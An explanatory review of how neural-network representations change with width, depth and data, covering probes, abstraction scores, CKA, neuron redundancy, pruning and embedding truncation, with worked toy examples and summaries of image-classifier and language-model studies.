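# How representations in large neural networks change with scale: abstraction, redundancy and invariance

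## Representations, scale, and how abstraction, redundancy and invariance are measured

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a long series of simple numerical steps. A training algorithm adjusts the network's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that control these steps, until the outputs fit a large collection of examples. The patterns of numbers that the network produces between input and output are its representations of the input. Two networks can give the same answers but represent the same input quite differently.

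Neural networks have grown enormously since the early 2010s, and researchers have asked whether their representations change in a regular way as they grow. Representations might become more abstract, encoding a property such as "cat" in the same way in different settings. They might become more redundant, with several parts of the network carrying the same information, or more invariant, staying the same when the input changes in a way that should not matter. They might also transfer better, becoming more useful for tasks, languages or kinds of data other than those that produced them. These four properties are easy to confuse, but a network can have one without another.

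### Layers, activations and probes

A network consists of layers, and each layer consists of units, also known as neurons. Width is the number of units in a layer, and depth is the number of layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes on the result, called its activation. The activations in a layer of 1,000 units form a list of 1,000 numbers, or a point in a space with 1,000 dimensions. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), a paper on whether different networks come to represent the world alike, defines a representation as a function that assigns such a list, called a vector, to every input. Each layer has its own activations, so a network has one representation of a photograph per layer. A feature is a property of the input that the network encodes, often as a direction in this space.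 A network can store more features than it has units by having features share units, which is called superposition.

Most current language models, and many image models, are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one running vector for each token. Every layer reads the running vectors, computes a correction and adds it:

new vector = old vector + the layer's output

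The running vector is called the residual stream, and its length is usually called the transformer's width. Every layer adds its output to this stream, so representations at different layers have the same width and are easy to compare. If a researcher deletes one layer, the next layer still receives the stream, missing only what the deleted layer would have added.

The result can depend on where in the network a researcher reads the vector. Huh and colleagues averaged a language model's activations over all the tokens of a caption, because the last token alone showed no strong agreement with image models. Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, instead used the vector at the token immediately before the model's answer. A finding about "the representation" in a model is therefore about one layer and one token position, or an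 average over several.

The most common tool for studying a representation is the linear probe, which *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced. Without changing the network, the researcher collects activations h at one layer for inputs with known labels, then fits weights w and an offset b so that the sign of w·h + b predicts the label. The probe is a flat boundary that separates, for example, cats from dogs, and its score is its accuracy on inputs that were not used to fit it. In the 2016 experiments, the classes became easier to separate at each successive layer. *LPASS* (2025), a study of language models that look for security flaws in code, describes the usual practice for such models as placing one probe after each layer to predict something simple, such as the number of lines in a piece of code.

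A successful probe shows that the information is present in a simple form, but not that the network uses it. Probes also succeed more easily in wide layers, because a flat boundary can split n points in general position into any two groups if the space has at least n − 1 dimensions.

### What "scale" can refer to

Scale can refer to at least five quantities: width, depth, the number of parameters, the amount of training data and the number of training steps. In a standard transformer, the parameter count is roughly 12 × depth × width², excluding the vocabulary embeddings, so doubling the depth doubles the count and doubling the width quadruples it. The amount of data and the number of steps can vary separately because a network can train on the same data several times. Researchers can study training on its own by comparing checkpoints, which are copies of one network saved part-way through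 training, but they cannot widen a network at fixed depth without adding parameters.

Developers seldom vary one quantity at a time when they scale a model. Meta's first LLaMA family of language models, from 2023, is typical. Its smallest member has 32 layers of width 4,096 and its largest has 80 layers of width 8,192, which raises the parameter count from about 7 billion to about 65 billion. The training text also grew, from 1 trillion to 1.4 trillion tokens. Developers want each released model to perform as well as possible for the computation used to train it, and a fixed amount of computation gives the best performance when model and data grow together. But this makes it harder to tell which change affected a model's representations. Zeng and Wang, for example, gave open Llama and Qwen models a task in which the rules reversed without warning, and measured the share of sessions in which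 a model worked out the whole reversal from a single error. That share rose with the logarithm of parameter count, with a correlation of 0.83. But the larger models in these families generally have both more layers and wider ones, so the correlation doesn't separate the effect of depth from that of width.

In *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, a review that lists more than 200 open research questions, Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) observed that most work on scaling dealt with benchmark performance and that there was "far less work" on how learned representations change. They asked whether scaling makes representations more universal across networks, whether it brings them closer to human ones, and whether it makes their structure more or less linear. The last question matters in practice because probes and many other tools for inspecting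 networks rely on the assumption that representations have linear structure. A good part of the evidence on these questions is newer than the review.

### Cats and dogs, photographed and sketched

A toy network with at most three units is enough to distinguish the four properties. It receives four kinds of input, photos and sketches of cats and dogs, and maps each kind to one point. The table shows four possible arrangements of these points. The "photo boundary" in the table is a probe fitted only to the two photo points.

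| Arrangement | Photo-cat | Photo-dog | Sketch-cat | Sketch-dog | Can one probe read the animal in all four? | Photo boundary, tested on sketches | Can a probe read the format? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) | Yes | 100% | Yes |
| Crossed | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | Yes | 50% (chance) | No |
| Format dropped | (1) | (−1) | (1) | (−1) | Yes | 100% | No |
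| Animal repeated | (1, 1, 0) | (−1, −1, 0) | (1, 1, 1) | (−1, −1, 1) | Yes | 100% | Yes |

In the parallel arrangement, the first coordinate encodes the animal and the second encodes the format. A probe fitted to photos puts its boundary where the first coordinate is zero, and the same boundary also separates the sketches by animal. The code for the animal is therefore abstract with respect to format.

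The crossed arrangement keeps the photos where they were and moves the sketches. The animal can still be read from the sum of the two coordinates, which is 1 for every cat and −1 for every dog. But the photo boundary can't separate the sketches, because both sketch points lie exactly on it. With a little noise around each point, half of the sketches would fall on each side. Someone who fitted a probe to all four kinds of input would report perfect accuracy in both arrangements and miss this difference.

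Deleting the second coordinate of the parallel arrangement, which encodes format, makes the representation invariant to format, so a sketched cat and a photographed cat now have the same representation. The parallel arrangement was already abstract but not invariant, because its two cats were one unit apart. A network that mapped every input to the same point would also be perfectly invariant, so invariance is informative only alongside a check that the representation still encodes something worth keeping, in this case the animal.

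Repeating the first coordinate produces redundancy. A probe can still read the animal from one copy if the other is deleted, whereas deleting the first coordinate of the parallel arrangement would lose that information. The second copy can also be useful, because averaging two copies with independent noise halves the noise variance.

How well a representation transfers depends on the new task. If the task is to tell sketches from photos, a simple probe can do it using the parallel or repeated arrangement, but no probe can do it using the arrangement without format, even though that arrangement's invariance was harmless, perhaps even helpful, for recognising animals. Researchers therefore measure transfer over a range of tasks. Huh and colleagues fitted linear probes on 78 image models for each of 19 classification tasks, and counted a task as solved when a model reached at least 80% of the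 best score among the 78.

### Scoring abstraction

The test of the photo boundary has a general form called cross-condition generalisation. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, developed it for recordings from the brains of monkeys. A condition is one combination of properties, such as photo-cat. The researcher picks some conditions from each side of the distinction, fits a probe to those, and tests it on the conditions left out:

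CCGP = (1/m) Σⱼ accuracy(probe fitted to training set j, tested on the remaining conditions)

Here CCGP stands for cross-condition generalisation performance, and the sum runs over the m ways of choosing the training conditions. An ordinary probe is also tested on unseen examples, but they come from the same conditions as its training examples.

The score depends on which choices enter the average. Bernardi and colleagues average over every possible choice. *Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determine learned representational geometry* (2024), which applied the measure to small artificial networks, fits the probe at one setting of the other properties and tests it at all the other settings. In the crossed arrangement, the second method gives 50%, because a probe fitted to photos performs at chance on sketches, and vice versa. The first method also includes probes fitted to cats in one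 format and dogs in the other, which find the diagonal boundary that separates all the cats from all the dogs. Two of the four possible choices therefore score 50% and two score 100%, for an average of 75%. The second method is the better test of whether a code for animals carries over from one format to another, because it keeps the formats separate.

The gap between the two kinds of probe also appears in trained networks and in monkeys' brains. Bernardi and colleagues trained a small network, with two hidden layers of 100 units, to report whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 8 was odd or even and whether it was above 4. The eight digits can be divided into two groups of four in 35 ways. An ordinary probe on the last hidden layer could decode nearly all 35 divisions almost perfectly, including arbitrary ones. Cross-condition generalisation was clearly above chance only for parity and size,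 the two divisions the network had learned to report. In one part of the monkeys' prefrontal cortex, just after an image appeared, ordinary probes identified with about 90% accuracy which of two hidden sets of rules was in force, but cross-condition generalisation was at chance. Zeng and Wang applied the method to language models, again with eight conditions and 35 divisions, and found a more abstract geometry in the sessions where a model had inferred the change of rules.

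A related score skips the probe and compares directions. In the parallel arrangement the step from dog to cat is (2, 0) for photos and (2, 0) for sketches, and the cosine of the angle between them is 1. In the crossed arrangement the steps are (2, 0) and (0, 2), with a cosine of 0. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, take this cosine, α, as their definition of abstraction and link it to the failure rate of a probe that moves to a new context:

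error ≈ Φ(−α d / 2σ)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, d is the distance between the two class averages in the new context, and σ is the spread of the data along the probe's direction. With d = 2 and σ = 0.5, the error is about 2% at α = 1, 16% at α = 0.5 and 50% at α = 0.

Parallel directions make generalisation likely but do not guarantee it. The formula assumes that the researcher first re-centres the boundary on the new context, but real probes are often applied without this step. If the sketches in the parallel arrangement are moved three units to the right, to (4, 1) and (2, 1), the cosine is still 1, but the old photo boundary now labels every sketch a cat.

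Cross-condition generalisation stays the same when the whole set of points shifts, rotates or grows by a common factor, but uneven stretching can change it. Suppose each point (x, y) in the crossed arrangement is replaced by (2x + y, x + 2y). The photos move to (2, 1) and (−2, −1), the sketches move to (1, 2) and (−1, −2), and the boundary fitted to the photos now classifies the sketches perfectly. The step is reversible, so it neither adds nor removes information, and a probe fitted to all four points is perfect both before and after. Abstraction therefore depends on how a network arranges information, which a single further layer can change.

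### Comparing two representations

Questions about convergence between networks need a different kind of score. Unit 17 in one network has no particular relation to unit 17 in another, and the two networks may differ in width. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, get round this by comparing relations between inputs. Both networks process the same n inputs. For each network one subtracts the average activation of every unit, then fills an n × n table with the inner product of every pair of inputs, a number that is large when two inputs have similar representations. If K and L are the two tables, centered kernel alignment is

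CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖)

The numerator is the sum of the products of the two tables' matching entries, and ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of K's squared entries. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), a survey, describes the result as the cosine of the angle between the two tables. The result ranges from 0 to 1.

CKA does not change when a representation is shifted, rotated, reflected or uniformly rescaled, or when its units are reordered. It does change under uneven stretching, which Kornblith and colleagues chose deliberately. Some older measures were unaffected by any invertible linear map, because the next layer could undo such a map. But when a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, and the inputs' vectors are linearly independent, some invertible linear map turns its representation into any other that meets these conditions.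 A measure unaffected by all such maps must therefore give all these representations the same score. Some image networks have layers wider than their whole training set, so this problem affects networks that a study of scale needs to compare. The relative amount of variation along different directions also carries information, since networks trained from different random starting points develop similar directions of greatest variation.

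The mutual nearest-neighbour score asks for less. For each input i, list the k inputs closest to it in each network, N(i) in the first and M(i) in the second, and average the share that the lists have in common:

score = (1/n) Σᵢ |N(i) ∩ M(i)| / k

A score of 1 means the neighbours are identical for every input, and 0 means none are shared. Researchers choose k, and *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) points out that the score trivially approaches 1 as k approaches the size of the whole set. Huh and colleagues used k = 10 with about 1,000 inputs. They had tried CKA first and found only a weak trend. They argue that CKA is too strict for their purpose, since the exact similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not be critical.

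This neighbour-based score stays the same under any transformation that preserves each input's set of neighbours, even if their order within the set changes. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the clearest example of how it differs from CKA. A nonlinear change to all distances that preserves their order cannot alter any neighbour set, but it can lower CKA. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that unrelated representations score above zero on both measures, so zero is not a reliable baseline for either.

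The cat and dog example shows that CKA and the neighbour score reveal little about abstraction. CKA is 0.69 between the parallel and crossed arrangements. It is 0.97 between the parallel arrangement and the one without format, and 0.99 between the parallel arrangement and the one with the animal repeated, so it barely changes when a representation becomes completely invariant or gains a duplicate unit. At k = 1 the neighbour score is exactly 1 in both of those last two comparisons, because every animal's nearest neighbour is the same animal in the other format. If the format coordinate of the parallel arrangement is tripled, a photographed cat's nearest neighbour becomes the photographed dog. The neighbour score against the original then falls to 0 and CKA falls to 0.62, even though the photo boundary still sorts every sketch correctly.

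## Wide image classifiers and neurons that duplicate one another

Many image classifiers have far more parameters than training images and classify every training image correctly, yet they usually keep improving on new images as researchers widen them. Classical statistics predicts instead that such models will fit the noise in their training examples and do badly on new ones. One possible explanation for the improvement is that beyond some width the extra neurons duplicate features the network already has instead of learning new ones. If so, the redundancy is helpful. Most of the evidence comes from image networks of 2019 to 2023, which are small by current standards.

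### Removing most of a layer at random

In *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021) examined the last hidden layer, whose activations the network uses directly to choose a class. They trained families of networks of different widths on three main tasks. The easiest was to tell whether a handwritten digit from MNIST was odd or even. The other two were to classify the photographs in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which each contain 60,000 small images, in 10 and 100 classes respectively. For the photographs they used convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image, so width means the number of filters per layer. The main family was Wide-ResNet-28, whose accuracy on new CIFAR-10 images rose from 84.1% with 16 neurons in the last hidden layer to 96.1% with 512.

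They then took the widest network for each task, kept a random subset of its last-layer neurons, set the rest to zero and, without retraining, measured the error on new images. They drew 500 random subsets of each size. Above a critical size, a subset did about as well as a complete network of the same width. The critical size was about 50 of 512 neurons for the digits, 100 of 512 for CIFAR-10 and 200 of 1,024 for CIFAR-100. Below that size, accuracy fell much faster.

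Good accuracy alone doesn't show duplication, because the deleted neurons might have carried different information that the task didn't need. Doimo and colleagues therefore used linear regression to predict every activation in the layer from those in the subset. Above the critical size, the regression explained almost all of the variance, and the remaining errors were almost uncorrelated between neurons, as independent noise would be. Below that size, the errors were large and correlated, because the subset lacked some real features.

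Dividing a layer's width by the critical size gives the number of such groups it contains, about ten for the digits and five for each set of photographs. The duplication is between groups, so a single neuron need not have a duplicate. Almost any 100 neurons in the CIFAR-10 network can form such a group, because the activations vary in few independent ways. Doimo and colleagues estimated that 2 coordinates were enough to describe the variation in the digit network, 12 in the CIFAR-10 network and 14 in the CIFAR-100 network.

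### What averaging over copies achieves

Copies are useful if their noise is independent. Suppose m groups each estimate the same signal s, and group i gives s + εᵢ, where the noise terms are independent and each has variance σ². The variance of their average is

(1/m²)(σ² + σ² + … + σ²) = (1/m²)(mσ²) = σ²/m

The standard deviation of the noise is therefore σ/√m. With 16 copies it falls to a quarter of σ, and halving it again would take 64 copies. The five or so groups in the CIFAR-10 network would reduce it to about 45% of σ.

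If the noise in any two copies has correlation ρ, the average of m copies has variance σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/m). At ρ = 0.1, averaging 16 copies reduces the standard deviation only to 40% of σ, and adding more copies can never reduce it below 32%. The lack of correlation among the regression errors is therefore a central part of the evidence.

Because the number of groups is proportional to the width W, averaging over them should make the noise shrink as 1/√W. Doimo and colleagues compared each network with an ensemble, the averaged outputs of up to 20 separately trained networks of the widest size. Once the network was wide enough, the gap in error between it and the ensemble shrank roughly as 1/√W, so doubling the width cut the gap to about 71% of its previous size. They call the match qualitative. Earlier work on the same digit task, with a different training procedure, had found a gap that shrank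 as 1/W, so the 1/√W scaling is not universal. The regression results are more direct evidence of duplication than this scaling is.

### When the copies appear

Wide networks formed these groups only when training continued until they made no errors on their training images. In a CIFAR-10 network with 512 last-layer neurons, the correlations between regression errors fell steadily until about the 160th pass through the data, when the full network first reached zero training error. Over the next 20 passes, random subsets of 128 and 256 neurons also reached zero training error, and accuracy on new images improved slightly. After that, neither changed much.

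The groups also required weight decay, a common training rule that continually shrinks the parameters towards zero. When Doimo and colleagues trained the same network on the same data without it, the regression errors stayed correlated throughout, and the subsets no longer followed the 1/√W pattern.

The width of the rest of the network mattered too. Widening only the last layer of a narrow CIFAR-10 network brought no improvement. In another design, DenseNet40, the researchers instead widened the earlier layers and held the last layer at 128 neurons. As few as 16 of those neurons could then fit the training set, compared with a few hundred in the ordinary version, so the critical size is not fixed by the images alone.

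The groups did not appear in the hardest test, on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Doimo and colleagues widened a standard network, ResNet50, until its last layer had 8,192 neurons, but it still misclassified about 8% of its training images. Even 4,096 of the neurons could not reconstruct the others. This layer was the widest in the study, yet it showed none of the duplication found in layers a sixteenth of its size.

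### Units that a network can lose and units that it can rebuild

Casper, Boix and colleagues (2019), in *Frivolous Units*, had already distinguished two ways in which a wide network can have more units than it needs. A unit is removable if deleting it leaves the outputs nearly unchanged. It is linearly redundant if its activation is a weighted sum of other units' activations. These properties can occur separately. Suppose two units always have the same activation, and the next layer gives them weights of 100.5 and −99.5. Together they contribute as much as one unit with a weight of 1, so a narrower network could compute the same function, but deleting either one alone would greatly change the output. A unit that is not linearly redundant can still be removable if its weights in the next layer are zero.

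Casper and colleagues measured removability as the share of units they could delete at random before 20% of the predicted labels changed. They measured linear redundancy by counting how many principal components accounted for 95% of a layer's variance and treating the units beyond that number as redundant. They took both measurements at widths from a quarter to four times the standard, in several network designs trained on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and synthetic data.

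In untrained networks with random weights, the expected number of units of either kind is proportional to the width. In trained networks, doubling the width usually more than doubled the number. For example, if 40 of a layer's 100 units are redundant and doubling the width multiplies that number by 2.2, the wider layer has 88 redundant units and 112 others. The share of non-redundant units falls from 60% to 56%, but their number rises from 60 to 112. Casper and colleagues likewise found that the number of non-redundant units grew, but more slowly than the width.

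The kind of surplus depended heavily on the random starting weights. In AlexNet, an older convolutional design, low-variance starting weights led mainly to removable units, and high-variance ones led mainly to linearly redundant units. Architecture also mattered. In Inception-v3 networks on ImageNet, the number of removable units grew faster than the width, but the number of linearly redundant units did not always. The optimiser, learning rate, batch size and number of training passes made little difference to the overall trend.

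Two of their results complicate the account in which copies help by averaging out noise. Networks that had memorised random labels also developed surplus units, so these units don't show that a network has learned something that will generalise. And weight decay had only a modest effect, whereas Doimo and colleagues found it essential. The findings probably differ because the studies used different criteria for redundancy. A layer can be linearly redundant by the 95% rule and still fail the independent-noise test if the remaining 5% contains correlated, useful information.

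### Size relative to the training set

The ImageNet result suggests that a layer's width matters relative to the difficulty of the task. In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) tested a similar idea for whole layers by changing the amount of data. They trained residual networks, image classifiers in which layers add their outputs to a running representation, and compared every pair of layers within each network using CKA. In wide or deep networks, a long run of consecutive layers had almost the same representation, a pattern they call block structure, which appears as a bright square in a chart of the scores. When they repeated the training of large networks, block structure appeared in every run, although its exact position varied.

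They then trained the same architectures on smaller parts of CIFAR-10. Narrow networks that had shown no block on the full training set developed one. Their number of parameters had not changed, so absolute size could not be the cause. On CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes, networks had to be deeper than on CIFAR-10 before a block appeared. If redundancy depends on size relative to data, it need not increase from one generation of models to the next, because developers usually enlarge the training set along with the model.

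High CKA within a block doesn't mean that its layers are identical. In networks with blocks, one direction accounted for most of the variation in each layer's activations, and CKA gives large directions very heavy weight. Suppose two layers share one direction with 90% of the variance, and the other 10% is spread evenly over ten directions that have nothing in common between the layers. Their CKA is

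0.9² / (0.9² + 10 × 0.01²) ≈ 0.999

When Nguyen and colleagues removed the direction of greatest variance from every layer's activations, the blocks almost disappeared. Each layer inside a block still computed a nonlinear transformation of its input.

Separate evidence also suggested that these layers added little to the task. Linear probes for the image class improved steadily through the layers of networks without a block, but hardly improved through the layers inside a block. Deleting groups of layers from the middle part of a network with a block reduced accuracy only slightly, while similar deletions did more damage in a network without one. The repeated representation also differed between networks trained from different random starting points with the same architecture and data, so the dominant direction is unlikely to be a feature the task requires.

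### Random subsets on new tasks

Even a layer with no duplicate neurons by the standard of Doimo and colleagues can contain far more neurons than a particular task needs. In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) took networks trained on ImageNet, kept a random subset of neurons from the last hidden layer, and trained a new linear probe on them to classify a different set of images. With 20% of the 2,048 neurons in ResNet50's last hidden layer, the probe's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was within 5% of its accuracy with all of them. Different random subsets gave nearly the same result. They call this diffused redundancy because the surplus is spread throughout the layer.

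Doimo and colleagues also studied ResNet50 and found no copies after training on ImageNet. The two findings are compatible because the tests differ. Doimo and colleagues kept the original output weights, tested the original 1,000-class task and required a subset of neurons to reconstruct the whole layer. Nanda and colleagues fitted new output weights for a much easier task. A linear classifier for ten classes uses at most nine directions in the representation, however many the layer has.

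The share of neurons a network could lose therefore varied with the task. For ResNet50 to retain 90% of its full accuracy, the researchers could discard 90% of the neurons on CIFAR-10 and on a set of 37 pet breeds, 50% on CIFAR-100, and only 20% on a set of 102 kinds of flower. Across designs, the share that could be discarded on CIFAR-10 ranged from 70% in a vision transformer with 384 neurons to 95% in VGG16, which has 4,096, but every network needed between about 100 and 200 neurons. If the number needed is roughly constant, wider layers would look more redundant in percentage terms. On the flowers, however, the number needed ranged from about 200 to more than 1,600.

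In a more controlled comparison, Nanda and colleagues retrained ResNet50 with smaller last layers, down to 8 neurons. The redundancy gradually disappeared, and the smallest version needed about 90% of its neurons. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training and so might encourage duplication, had almost no effect. Training on images altered to mislead the network increased redundancy. Pre-training on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection, also increased it, by an amount that varied with the new task. Nguyen and colleagues' experiments with smaller training sets would suggest the opposite, but the ImageNet-21k result concerns new tasks. Richer training data may produce features that let a network solve an easy task with fewer neurons.

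As Nanda and colleagues removed neurons, accuracy fell mainly on a few classes, a pattern that an average can hide. The surplus neurons were therefore more dispensable for some kinds of image than for others.

### Why pruning weights gives a different answer

Redundancy can be counted in individual weights as well as in neurons. Schoots, Jackson and colleagues (2024), in *The Propensity for Density in Feed-forward Models*, trained small image networks at widths from 0.1 to 5 times the standard. They then repeatedly deleted the smallest 2% of the weights in each layer, without retraining, until accuracy had dropped by 5%. The table shows the average share of weights left at that point. Adam and Adagrad are training algorithms.

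| Network | 0.1× width | 0.5× | 1× | 2× | 5× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 70.6% | 50.7% | 43.3% | 39.0% | 32.2% |
| Convolutional with Adam, CIFAR-10 | 77.8% | 54.0% | 43.0% | 36.4% | not trained |
| Convolutional with Adagrad, CIFAR-10 | 55.8% | 32.1% | 29.3% | 29.5% | not trained |
| Residual, CIFAR-10 | 55.0% | 53.1% | 53.1% | 54.4% | not trained |

Schoots and colleagues describe the proportion of weights that can be pruned as largely independent of width. That is accurate for the residual networks, but in the fully connected ones the proportion rose from 29% in the narrowest to 68% in the widest. They were comparing their results with a stricter possibility, that a wide network needs no more weights than a standard one. In that case the widest fully connected network would have needed only 6% of its weights, but it needed 32%. The number of weights needed grew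 37-fold, from about 17,000 in the narrowest network to about 620,000 in the widest, while the total grew 81-fold.

Wide networks may still fill up with copies despite this result, because magnitude pruning, which deletes the smallest weights, can miss copies completely. *Transferable Graph Metanetworks* (2026) gives the exact conditions under which a wide network reproduces a narrow one by copying each neuron. The weights from all the copies of one neuron to any single copy of another can take any values that add up to the original weight.

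Suppose the copies of each neuron divide its outgoing weights evenly. Every weight in a layer then shrinks by the same factor, so their ranking by size stays the same. Pruning the smallest 30% of weights in the wide network removes every copy of the smallest 30% in the narrow network, and has the same effect on the output. So if a network were made entirely of copies, exactly the same proportion of its weights could be pruned as in the narrow network it duplicates.

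Deleting neurons at random gives a very different result in this network. With one copy of each neuron, losing half the neurons destroys half the features. With 16 copies, each feature keeps about eight, give or take two, and is very unlikely to disappear. As the network widens, the proportion of prunable weights could therefore stay constant, as in Schoots and colleagues' residual networks, while its tolerance for lost neurons grows, as in most of Casper and colleagues' experiments. If one copy instead had all the weight and the others had none, pruning would identify almost all of the surplus. Weight decay favours the even division because it penalises the sum of the squared weights, which is smallest for a fixed total when the weights are equal.

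This calculation makes the results compatible, but it doesn't show that the networks in the 2024 experiments contained copies. Schoots and colleagues used no weight decay, and they stopped training at a chosen loss or at the point of lowest validation loss. Doimo and colleagues found that omitting weight decay or stopping too early prevented clean copies from forming. The wide networks may instead have spread more features over more weights.

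Schoots and colleagues considered three explanations of their own. The first was that weights that start small stay small, so the share that can be pruned is fixed before training. If the smallest 40% of weights before training were unrelated to the smallest 40% after it, 16% of all weights would fall in both groups. The overlap was below 16% in the first two layers of the wider fully connected networks, which counts against this explanation there, but it reached about 59% in convolutional networks trained with Adam. The other two explanations were that wide networks learn different functions and that their neurons become more specialised. The evidence for both was inconclusive.

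How much of a network can be pruned also depends on the stopping rule. Schoots and colleagues compared each pruned network with its own original accuracy. *On the Predictability of Pruning Across Scales* (2021) instead modelled the error, and found that width, depth and the share of weights kept could be traded against one another without changing it. If the limit is a fixed error, a wide network can lose more weights because it usually starts with a lower error. *Constraint Learning by Optimizing over Trained Neural Networks* (2026), a tutorial on using trained networks inside optimisation problems, compared pruning at widths from 10 to 1,000. Any pruning harmed the very small networks, whereas the large ones were most accurate after heavy pruning.

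*Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why copies might be common. It analyses wide networks whose neurons fall into groups, where the neurons in each group copy one neuron of a narrow network. For the copying to work, each neuron's incoming weights must have the right average over each group but can otherwise vary freely. The number of constraints per neuron therefore stays the same however wide the layer becomes, so a very wide network has ample room for solutions with copies, although ordinary training might settle on other solutions.

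### Tests in language models

Large language models cannot normally reach zero error on their training text, because the next word is partly unpredictable. They therefore do not meet the conditions in which Doimo and colleagues found clean copies, and any redundancy in them is likely to be less complete.

Jha and Reagen (2025), in *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models*, isolated the effect of width better than most studies of language models. They trained LLaMA-style models from scratch at base sizes of 70, 130 and 250 million parameters. At each size, they varied only the number of hidden neurons in each layer's feed-forward part, from one to eight times the width of the residual stream. They then estimated how many directions these neurons' activations occupied in each model.

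They used two estimates. If pᵢ is the share of the variance along direction i, the first is 1/Σpᵢ², which mainly counts strong directions, and the second is exp(−Σpᵢ log pᵢ), which gives more weight to weak ones. Suppose ten strong directions share half the variance equally and 100 weak ones share the rest equally. The first estimate is 36 and the second is 63. With 1,000 weak directions instead of 100, the first rises only to 40 but the second to 200.

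In the trained models, the second estimate grew almost in proportion to width. The first grew roughly as width to the power 0.4 to 0.6, so eight times as many neurons gave only about 2.3 to 3.5 times as many strong directions. Exact copies would have added no directions, and copies with independent noise would have added almost only weak ones. The extra neurons therefore did more than duplicate existing features, but they added strong directions at a steeply falling rate as width increased. These estimates can't show whether the weak directions are noise or rare features. The fits for the strong directions were also poor, particularly for the smallest and largest models.

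Takeshita and colleagues (2025) repeated the random-subset test on six text encoders, models that turn a passage into a single vector, or embedding, for searching or sorting documents. In *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact*, they removed half the embedding dimensions at random, and performance on 26 retrieval and classification tasks fell by less than 10%. One encoder, E5-Mistral, kept 90% of its retrieval performance after losing the last 90% of its 4,096 dimensions.

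They doubt that duplication is the reason. As they trained two encoders further, the dimensions became less correlated, but half-size embeddings kept the same share of full-size performance. They propose instead that many dimensions reduce performance, so random removal discards harmful dimensions along with useful ones. In E5-large, 430 of the 1,024 dimensions each raised the average classification score when removed on their own. The gains were only around 0.0002 on a score of 0.714, however, and many could be due to chance.

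Weak correlations between pairs of dimensions also don't rule out the kind of duplication that Doimo and colleagues described. If several hundred dimensions are all random mixtures of the same 100 signals, a typical pair has a correlation of only about 0.1, close to what Takeshita and colleagues measured in one of their encoders, yet almost any 100 of the dimensions determine all the others. Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025), in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, do attribute the effect to redundancy. Two of their encoders classified text almost as well with 8 dimensions, 0.2% of the total, as with all of them, but E5-large lost about 13 points when they cut its embeddings to 128 dimensions, an eighth of the total. Retrieval needed more dimensions than classification, which fits the task dependence seen in image networks.

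Some newer encoders are redundant by design. *When Is 0.1% Enough?* (2026) explains that Gemini Embedding and Qwen3-Embedding use Matryoshka training, which makes the first part of an embedding useful by itself. Truncation tests on these models partly measure the effect of that training, so they reveal less about the effect of size.

Models that generate text tolerated such cuts much less reliably. Takeshita and colleagues removed the first or last half of the final representation in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, just before each model chooses its next token. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama's accuracy fell from 68% to about 58%, and Qwen's fell from 72% to 71%. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading test, all four shortened versions scored exactly 50.07, which seems to be at least 97% of the original scores. A model that never gives an answer would also score 50.07, because that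 percentage of the questions have no answer. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems that require several written steps, accuracy fell from about 76% to between 1% and 5%.

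## Deep language models and layers that repeat similar work

A new layer can do something that extra neurons in an existing layer can't, because it can use the results of all the layers before it. A deep language model might therefore build more abstract features than a shallow one. It might also use the extra layers to repeat similar work, much as some wide image classifiers fill a layer with groups of neurons that duplicate one another. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) compared 132 open models and found that deeper models tend to score higher on benchmarks, even after controlling for width. However, the regression left out the amount of training data, and a correlation can't show what the added layers do.

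### Three accounts of what depth does

*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways a network might use its layers. Under compositional assembly, each layer combines the features below it into higher-level ones. Under procedural assembly, the layers move a token's representation along a smooth path, and a deeper network takes more, smaller steps along the same path. Under ensemble averaging, many layers approximate the same change, each with its own error, and the errors partly cancel when the residual stream adds the layers' outputs.

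| | Composing features | Smooth path | Averaging similar layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representations of simple inputs | Stop changing early | Change throughout | Change throughout |
| Best match in a 40-layer model for layer 10 of a 20-layer model | Layer 10 | Layer 20 | Layer 20 |
| Size of each middle layer's update as depth grows | Need not shrink | Shrinks | Shrinks |
| Directions of successive updates | No general prediction | Similar | Nearly unrelated |
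| Loss due to limited depth, with ℓ layers | Depends on the data | About 1/ℓ³ | About 1/ℓ |

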